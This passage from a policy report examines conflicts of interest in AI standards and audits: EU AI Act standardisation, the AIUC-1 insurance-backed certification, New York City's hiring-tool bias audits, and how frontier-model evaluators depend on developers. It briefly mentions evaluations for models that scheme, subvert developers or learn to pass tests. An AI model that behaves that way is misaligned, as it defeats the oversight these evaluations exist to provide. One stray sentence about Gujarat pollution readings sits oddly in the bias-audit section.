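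Seats are a crude measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. These are important positions, but the EU's grants to the four official representatives of small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups together average about €4.2 million a year, for standards of every kind. A large technology company can assign several full-time staff to AI standards alone. Büthe and Mattli's reasoning suggests that this difference in resources matters most in the early drafting, before a text becomes public.

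The Commission also has a fair point that most of the necessary expertise is in industry and that companies will be the main users. A standard written without them might be impossible to apply. That is a reason to include companies, but it doesn't explain why their representatives should be anonymous.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 and asked for affiliations, minutes and declarations of interest to be made public. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it appears in the Official Journal, so the 2024 judgment gives nobody a right to the drafts. This may be sound law, but it guarantees access only after the standard's content has been settled. Outsiders can comment on a draft earlier, during a public enquiry, but the AI Standards Hub notes that until drafts reached this stage, getting a clear picture of the work required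 insider access or fragments of minutes. The European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to make the process more open and inclusive, but this finding did not make the affiliations public.

#### How far the Commission controls the result

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and it has shown that it will use its judgement. It considered ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a possible basis for the Act's quality management rule, but rejected it because "risk" means something different in the Act. Broadly, the ISO standard covers risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Companies that already held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would have benefited if the Commission had accepted the standard.

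Seven Commission officials are non-voting observers of JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft against a checklist, whose criteria include whether another tester could reproduce the tests. They found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fit together. The Commission has also decided to use its own staff for the final assessment, though it could have hired consultants. This is better oversight of a private supplier than most regulators manage.

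Its weakness is the lack of a ready alternative. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. A regulator without a substitute will find it hard to reject a poor standard that companies have been waiting for.

#### The delays

The standards were due by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported that they would be delayed until 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements in the Act that no international standard had covered. These are ordinary reasons for a delay, so there is no need to suspect companies of stalling.

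In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted "exceptional" measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. This probably saves time, but it also gives the final say over the text to people whose employers could afford to fund their participation.

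When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had cited no harmonised standard under the AI Act, so none gave a presumption of conformity. Publication by CEN and CENELEC does not create that presumption, because the Commission reviews standards afterwards. Even a standard that met the year-end target would therefore be unlikely to have legal effect before 2027.

The delay led the Commission to propose in November 2025 that the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards and other support, with final dates of December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. This would avoid unfairly penalising companies for missing a target nobody had defined. But a company that expects the rules to be expensive would gain from each month the standards committee spends arguing, and its own employees may sit on that committee. The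 final dates are the important safeguard because they limit how much anyone could gain from delay.

### AIUC-1: a standard from a company that sells insurance

No law requires AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. These systems carry out tasks with little supervision, such as writing software or handling customers' complaints. The American start-up behind the standard, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), combines it with independent audits and insurance. A developer that passes the audit gets a certificate to show customers and can seek insurance against the agent's mistakes.

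The theory behind this is attractive because an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to find them in advance, unlike a credit rating agency. Whether it holds depends on who bears the losses. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million insured loss, so the expected cost is $20,000, and certifying and insuring it would bring in $15,000. A firm that pays the whole claim should reject the agent. A firm that arranges the policy and leaves 90% of the losses to other insurers faces an expected cost of only $2,000, so it profits from approving the agent. A regulator should therefore ask how much of the risk is kept by the firm that writes the standard. Insurance also gives no reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim, such as a small unfairness to many people.

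AIUC authorises the auditors who check companies against its standard, AIUC-1. Schellman (2026), a security assessment firm, announced in February that it was the first of these auditors. For ISO/IEC 42001, auditors are authorised by accreditation bodies separate from the organisations that wrote the standard. AIUC has little reason to authorise incompetent auditors if it is exposed to the losses, but it also wants companies to adopt its standard, an interest that an outside accreditor would not have.

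Large buyers have a say in the standard's contents through a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies. Since buyers rely on the certificates, they should want strict criteria. But a buyer can also be an assessed company. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had its own AI agent certified and is joining the consortium.

The AIUC-1 standard has been gaining institutional support. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, agreed to let certified companies show the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. A joint offering with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, is more important. It pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used examination of how a service provider protects its customers' data. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the combination of established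 audit practice with technical tests that auditors repeat every quarter, though the company she runs, Schellman, sells this work.

Quarterly retesting improves on a yearly certificate because an agent can change whenever its developer updates the underlying model. Accountants are also bound by professional rules on independence. But in a SOC 2 examination the assessed company chooses and pays its auditor, so the joint offering does not remove the issuer-pays conflict. Large customers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract, so the offering also makes AIUC-1 part of a process that many software suppliers already can't avoid.

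A standard in that position is an obvious candidate when a government needs one quickly. Desai notes that a White House accord with AI companies in September 2026 called for outside auditors or evaluators without defining who qualifies or what independence requires. To fill that gap, officials could use AEF-1, which evaluators of frontier models wrote for their own work, or adapt something like AIUC-1. CUSIP's history suggests settling a few terms before a rule refers to such a standard: free public access to the text, a licence that lets other bodies copy and amend it, and accreditation of auditors by someone other than its owner. AIUC might well accept these terms in return for official recognition, but it would have much less reason to do so once every supplier already needed the certificate.

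## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

AIUC-1 certification is voluntary, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to buy an independent audit of it every year. The law, enforced since July 2023, was the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so it provides the earliest evidence of what happens when a law creates a private market for AI audits.

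### What employers must buy and publish

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion, and which "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define that last phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The same product can therefore require an audit at one employer but not at another.

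That employer must hire an independent auditor each year to compare how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine the employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. An employer whose audit shows unequal treatment may keep using the tool unchanged.

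This is an issuer-pays arrangement. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) summarises the independence rule as a ban on auditors with a financial stake in the product's success or the employer's finances. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a stake. Auditors also don't need accreditation. Most employers lease their software from a vendor that holds much of the data an auditor needs, and the law doesn't require the vendor to provide it.

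### What a good impact ratio leaves out

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = one group's selection rate ÷ the most-selected group's selection rate

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 500 of the men and 420 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.84. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but the auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said their clients cared about the 0.8 threshold anyway.

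Now suppose another 200 applicants did not state their sex, so the auditor left them out. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for women was 420 out of 1,200, or 35%, and the ratio was 0.70. If the tool advanced them all instead, women did slightly better than men. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) did this calculation in *Auditing the Audits* for published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. They found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest.

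For tools that give candidates a score, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers rarely interview half their applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of women's share to men's is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men and five are women, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.33.

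An auditor may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which mostly affects indigenous applicants, and the law does not require figures on age or disability. An employer can post an audit that relies mainly on other employers' data. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, which happened in 16% of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected. Some of these audits used a random number generator to produce the candidates' scores, so nobody could learn anything about the tool from their results.

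Even an accurate impact ratio measures only the software, so a job seeker who sees a poor result still doesn't know whether the company's human recruiters would be fairer.

### Few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They checked 391 employers in October and November 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

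The count of published audits doesn't measure compliance, because an employer without one may have no automated hiring tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers' sampling pool included some employers already known to have published audits, which would raise the count, though the students probably missed a few reports too.

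Gerchick, of the American Civil Liberties Union, and her colleagues searched for much longer. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, with a separate audit for each tool and type of job. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, though some of the employers that didn't publish again may have stopped using the tool.

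The two studies report different results in large part because one counted ratios and the other counted audits. Wright and colleagues found nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 in each, so a small share of low ratios can appear in a large share of audits. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample.

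The published audits may not be typical. According to several auditors cited by Wright and colleagues, clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8. Under federal law as it stood in 2024, publishing a low ratio could have helped a regulator or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. A single violation lasting all year would cost at most $547,500 in city fines. If an employer put its chance of paying that at 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected fine for not publishing would be about $11,000, and its lawyers might well advise against publishing.

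### What auditors said about their work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked under the law or had expertise in it, between July 2023 and January 2024. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. In some early audits, another department of the employer did the work, on the theory that it was independent enough. Several interviewees also sold training, legal advice or data services, and two said such work was more lucrative than auditing. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The interviewees disagreed about whether a bias auditor could properly advise its clients.

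An auditor that wanted to please a client would have had many chances to skew the results. One interviewee said that somebody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let auditors exclude some historical data if they disclose the exclusion, and largely let them decide how to examine the algorithm and interpret the evidence. Poor data could also distort an honest audit. Vendors resisted sharing records, and one client with no data on applicants' sex assumed that half were women.

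The law did have some benefits. Private firms started auditing at once, so the city did not need to hire its own testing staff. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes how one of these firms, Eticas.ai, has since automated much of the work. Some interviewees said that an audit made clients document their systems and discuss them properly for the first time. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Dropping the tools removes any bias in the software, but it may not reduce discrimination if the recruiters who take over are no fairer.

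### What the state found when it checked the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper summarizes the main findings. The department waited for complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached it. The department had reviewed the postings of 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

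The 17 were potential violations, and a company may have had more than one. The comparison is still strong evidence because both sets of officials examined the same companies under the same law.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Auditors such as DCI sell more audits when the city enforces the law, so in this respect their interests match the public's.

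There is less evidence that practice has changed. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the Comptroller's audit as the notable development under the law, which suggests no prominent case had followed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, but the department has many other laws to enforce. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect employees.

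### Scope, enforcement or conflicted auditors

The evidence best supports a combination of narrow scope and passive enforcement. Narrow scope most directly explains the small number of audits, since 23 of the 26 employers that answered the survey said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check. Because enforcement was passive, an employer that was in scope could publish a defective audit, or none, at little risk. Each problem made the other worse, because complaints were supposed to trigger enforcement and applicants could rarely know there was anything to complain about.

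The law's scope was narrow partly because of lobbying. Groves and colleagues read 46 public comments on the draft rules and found that civil society groups often wanted to delete the "substantially assist" test, while industry wanted to keep it, which the city did. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that vendors and large employers had pushed to weaken the definition. This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, but it benefited the companies that would have had to buy audits rather than the firms selling them. Audit firms argued for independent audits, which also served their own interests.

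Auditors' conflicts of interest are real, but they cannot explain why there are so few audits. A lenient auditor makes compliance cheap and safe, so a market full of lenient auditors should have produced many flattering reports, which clients would have had little reason to hide. Conflicts may have distorted the audits that did appear. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. It may have been lenient, or its clients may have published only good results. The engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings, but none of these studies recalculated the ratios from the original applicant records, so the effect of auditors' conflicts remains unknown.

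The researchers mostly propose changes to scope and enforcement. Wright and colleagues would cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, so that a missing audit would be easy to notice. Wright and colleagues also suggest a legal minimum for the impact ratio. A minimum would give the audits consequences, but it would also give employers whose tools fall just short more reason to seek a lenient auditor, so the city would need to re-check a sample of the results.

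### Whether certified auditors would do better

Training and certifying auditors could improve audits. More than half of the audits Gerchick and colleagues examined contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the law's definition and compares every group with the most-selected one. Competent auditors using a common method should make fewer such mistakes.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 professionals and experts about turning AI assurance into a profession. The interviewees broadly agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need, how to apply it and who should certify them. The study concludes that certification is "not a silver bullet"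 and recommends separate tracks for different specialisms, because an auditor of financial software needs different knowledge from one who works on social media.

This is a good reason not to settle on a single syllabus yet. Some interviewees also warned that standards can limit what an assessment covers. For example, Local Law 144 required figures for sex and race, and nearly every auditor published only those. An exam based on today's methods could similarly teach auditors to calculate impact ratios and overlook other problems in future hiring tools.

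BABL AI sells both audits under the New York law and training in AI governance, and its chief executive was one of the 15 interviewees, according to Werner (2025), in *BABL AI Recognized by Ada Lovelace Institute as a Key Voice*. His experience is relevant, but firms like his could profit from certification if it required training or kept out newcomers.

Certification would not change who pays the auditor either. *Going pro?* calls an assessment "third-party" only when the reviewer has no contract with the company under review, so New York's independent auditors are second-party assessors. The threat of losing a certificate, or one of the licences that some other US jurisdictions plan for AI auditors, could still discourage leniency, but the threat of losing their certification did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest.

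## Evaluators of frontier models and their dependence on the companies they test

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an evaluator needs the developer's permission each time it wants to test one before release. New York City's bias auditors also need data from employers, but the city has thousands of employers, so an auditor that offends one can work for others. Two of the best-known evaluators of frontier models are METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks without human help, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers. Both have tested OpenAI's models before release and published reports that OpenAI reviewed first.

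### From invitation to publication

Developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and rarely publish the terms, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). One of the more detailed public accounts is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes excerpts from its contracts. An evaluation typically goes through six steps:

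1. Invitation. The developer decides whether to have an outside evaluation, which risks it should cover and who will do it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, writes that they may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the judgement to them. A developer can ask biologists whether its model helps with weapons and ask nobody whether it deceives users.
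2. Contract. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's excerpts treat the contract's own terms as confidential, along with everything an unreleased model produces during the tests. An evaluator may therefore need permission even to describe the conditions it worked under.
3. Access. By default, OpenAI provides models that it intends to release. Where it thinks a test requires more, it may add a "helpful-only" version, which answers requests that the public version would refuse, or let the evaluator read the model's written reasoning. Without these, an evaluator can mistake a refusal for an inability.
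4. Testing. The developer controls how long the evaluator has and how heavily it can use the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) includes an answer that evaluators had higher limits than the public but still faced explicit caps. A developer may also keep a record of the evaluator's questions, which could help it train the next model to pass the same test. OpenAI says it keeps no such data where the evaluation requires this.
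5. Review. The evaluator sends its draft to the developer. OpenAI says it checks for confidential material and factual errors. But the clause it published requires its written approval before publication and lists no grounds for refusing.
6. Publication. The developer summarises the findings in its system card, and the evaluator may publish a longer report. The principles for assessors that OpenAI issued in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is sensible for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but it also delays bad news.

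Limits on access and time can change a result even if the developer never edits the text. Suppose an evaluator has 300 tasks and wants the model to attempt each one ten times, using a million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure use) per attempt. That requires 3 billion tokens, which would take 15 days under a cap of 200 million a day. If the developer allows only ten days, the evaluator must cut back to six attempts per task. For a dangerous task at which the model succeeds one time in ten, the chance of seeing at least one success then falls from 65% to 47%, so the evaluator is more likely to miss the ability than to find it.

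Under another of OpenAI's excerpts, evaluators can publish non-commercial research without approval if the results come from the publicly available version of the model. An evaluator whose draft was blocked could therefore repeat its tests after the release, but that would be too late to affect the decision to release the model.

### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is still using the model internally. Testing only the finished model also tells an outsider little about the company's own monitoring.

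On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators inside the companies they test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and a right to publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, the non-profit laboratory Transluce and Goodfire, a for-profit company that studies the internal workings of models. Their terms are easier to compare because all four are dealing with the same developer at the same time.

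#### Payment

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or model credits, and says that the compensation never depends on the results. Some assessors decline it, but OpenAI's 2025 account doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether Apollo charged for its earlier work. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access and credits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff are taking payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

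Goodfire has the most obvious commercial ties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work because the main audience for Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's researchers. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should not count it as an independent check.

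#### Access

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access the two sides have agreed on. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building evaluations around a developer's safety claims in this way. This gives the evaluator something definite to disprove, but it could miss a danger that no claim covers.

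Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

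#### Publication

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents a careless remark from becoming a finding, but it would also apply to an employee's warning about a problem that the documents don't show. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

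Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, and can disclose when these have meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because OpenAI says the programme will concentrate at first on models during training and internal use. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may act on it, but not to the public or outside regulators.

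NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots still offer much more than a few days with a finished model, and Mowshowitz is right to give OpenAI credit for agreeing to them when nobody had forced it to. Their main weakness is that they are voluntary, so OpenAI is free not to repeat them.

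### Who does the testing and who funds it

Outside evaluators do a minority of the tests that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per system card. The same outside organisations recur across developers, and developers fund some of the organisations that help evaluate their models. Much of the money comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than random allocation would make it.

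If one large donor changed its priorities, several evaluators could be weakened at once, and donors' interests help decide which risks get attention. Having few funders is not itself a conflict of interest, though, because a foundation with no stake in AI companies may be willing to pay for harsh reports. The map is limited to what evaluators and funders disclose. Because it starts from system cards, which developers write, it would miss an evaluation that a developer chose not to cite. A simple count also gives a short quiz the same weight as a month's investigation.

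These organisations also share people. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a hostile account of the field, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the same people sit on several boards. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was once its chief operating officer. He was also a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded AIUC, the insurance start-up behind AIUC-1. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, and they don't show that anybody changed a finding. But they mean that two evaluators who agree may be less independent of each other than they look.

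Evaluation reports usually contain little about the evaluators' ties to the companies they test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems from zero to two for how fully they covered each of several topics. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for "integrity", which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

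The detailed scores are worse for outside evaluators than the averages suggest. Only three reports got any credit for integrity, and all three came from developers. The seven reports by METR, Apollo and the UK's AISI scored zero, so a regulator reading one of them would have had to look elsewhere to find out who paid for it. The scores measure what a report discloses, so a zero does not mean the evaluator had anything to hide, and AISI is a public body with no fees to declare. The sample is small and ends in February 2025.

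Outsiders have more freedom once a model is public. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 outside sources published after release. The outside sources covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Developers' reporting was sparse and had declined on bias and environmental impact. But only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as the sources of their training data, and they said in interviews that they gave these disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators cared about them.

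### How access can bind an evaluator that takes no fee

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, said in October 2026 that evaluators were telling her they had to be careful because they wanted developers to "let us back in". Bauer-Kahan then asked what the evaluators were avoiding saying to keep their access and contracts. CalMatters reported her remarks in a story also available as Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026).

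This evidence is second-hand, and Bauer-Kahan did not name the evaluators or point to a finding that one of them had softened. But the incentive she describes is real, even for evaluators that refuse fees. For a non-profit, the value of a client (*V* in the first section's calculation) includes everything that depends on seeing models early, such as grants, publications, recruits and influence over policy. Suppose that its donors would give $2 million a year less if it could no longer test unreleased models, and that a harsh report adds 20 percentage points to the chance of exclusion. An honest but harsh report would then cost it $400,000 on average for each year that the exclusion would last.

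Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI ends around the middle of January 2027. The two intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating for that access while it finishes its report on OpenAI, which would give any evaluator a reason to hold back. Transluce has been unusually open about its terms, and there is no sign that it will do so.

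Developers also depend on evaluators, because they want credible names in their system cards and have few to choose from. If OpenAI dropped METR after a critical report, journalists and rival companies would notice. That attention probably does more to protect an evaluator with a major finding than one making smaller choices, such as whether to call a safeguard "weak" or "improvable", or whether to spend its last week on the test most likely to embarrass the developer. Outsiders wouldn't notice those choices, and the evaluator itself may not realise why it made them.

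Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the findings of evaluators that had early access with those of outsiders who tested the same model after release. If the early evaluators' findings were consistently milder on the same questions, and the developer had not changed the model in between, Bauer-Kahan's worry would be much better supported.

### The developers' reasons for limits

The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments argues for restricting access, mainly for security reasons. An evaluator with poor security could leak a helpful-only model, which could give a criminal the assistance that the public version refuses. The Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive it, and to get "only the minimum information necessary". It also wants to protect trade secrets such as training data.

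Its other reasons are practical. Repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and the results will never match exactly because frontier models behave partly at random. Qualified assessors are scarce, and their methods vary in quality. A bad evaluation can be worse than none if it raises a false alarm or wrongly reassures people.

A more limited role for outsiders sometimes makes sense. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI instead asked outside reviewers to assess its methods over several weeks. It changed the retraining process in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

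These reasons justify some of the limits but not all of them. Security can justify making evaluators work on the company's premises and devices, trade secrets can justify removing a technical detail from a report, and the shortage of experts can justify having fewer evaluations. None of these reasons requires the developer to pick its own evaluator, have an open-ended right to approve the text, or keep the contract's terms secret. The Forum's report describes the practices of the Forum's own members, who benefit from that discretion, and gives much less attention to the risk that a developer will use that discretion to avoid a bad result.

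### Whether the proposed safeguards reduce dependence

#### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to report whether they met them. METR and Transluce have used it.

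Some of the checklist reduces dependence, such as the rule that the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Much of the rest requires disclosure, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that even the disclosure requirements have large gaps. For example, one question is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

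Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. To its credit, METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. But the evaluator still had a personal reason to please Anthropic, and a rule removing anyone in such talks from the evaluation would have dealt with that.

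He also objects that the ban on control applies only to the developer under evaluation, so a rival could control the evaluator as long as the disclosures named it. An evaluator controlled by a rival might judge the developer too harshly. His example is Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested, though he accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it.

Bak-Coleman overstates his case when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured", because his examples show relationships but no distorted findings. But he is right that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to be given access again, and readers can allow for that, but the developer can still refuse it.

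#### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* is more ambitious, proposing that auditors check how a company as a whole manages risk. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC, define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

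The levels would be useful because a regulator who saw an evaluation labelled AAL-1 in a system card would know not to treat it as proof that the company had hidden nothing. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word because it gets more access to the company's records, models and staff. But unless someone else can compel the company to provide that access, an auditor has more to lose from a dispute with the company at AAL-2 than at AAL-1.

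The paper's conflict rules do more to reduce dependence. It proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, which would cover the job talks that AEF-1's checklist missed. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots also mention such periods. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. A body modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies could withdraw accreditation from auditors that do poor work, which would make leniency riskier. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' pooled fund is one such alternative.

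#### The letter on embedded evaluators

The most direct attempt to deal with access is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter published on 18 September, six days after Amodei's proposal. More than 200 people have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and many evaluators. It asks developers to accept five conditions:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control, no owners or governors from frontier AI companies, no other significant business with those companies, and no payment that depends on their findings.
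- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, with redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security and privacy.
- Companies should not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, and their funding should survive such conclusions.
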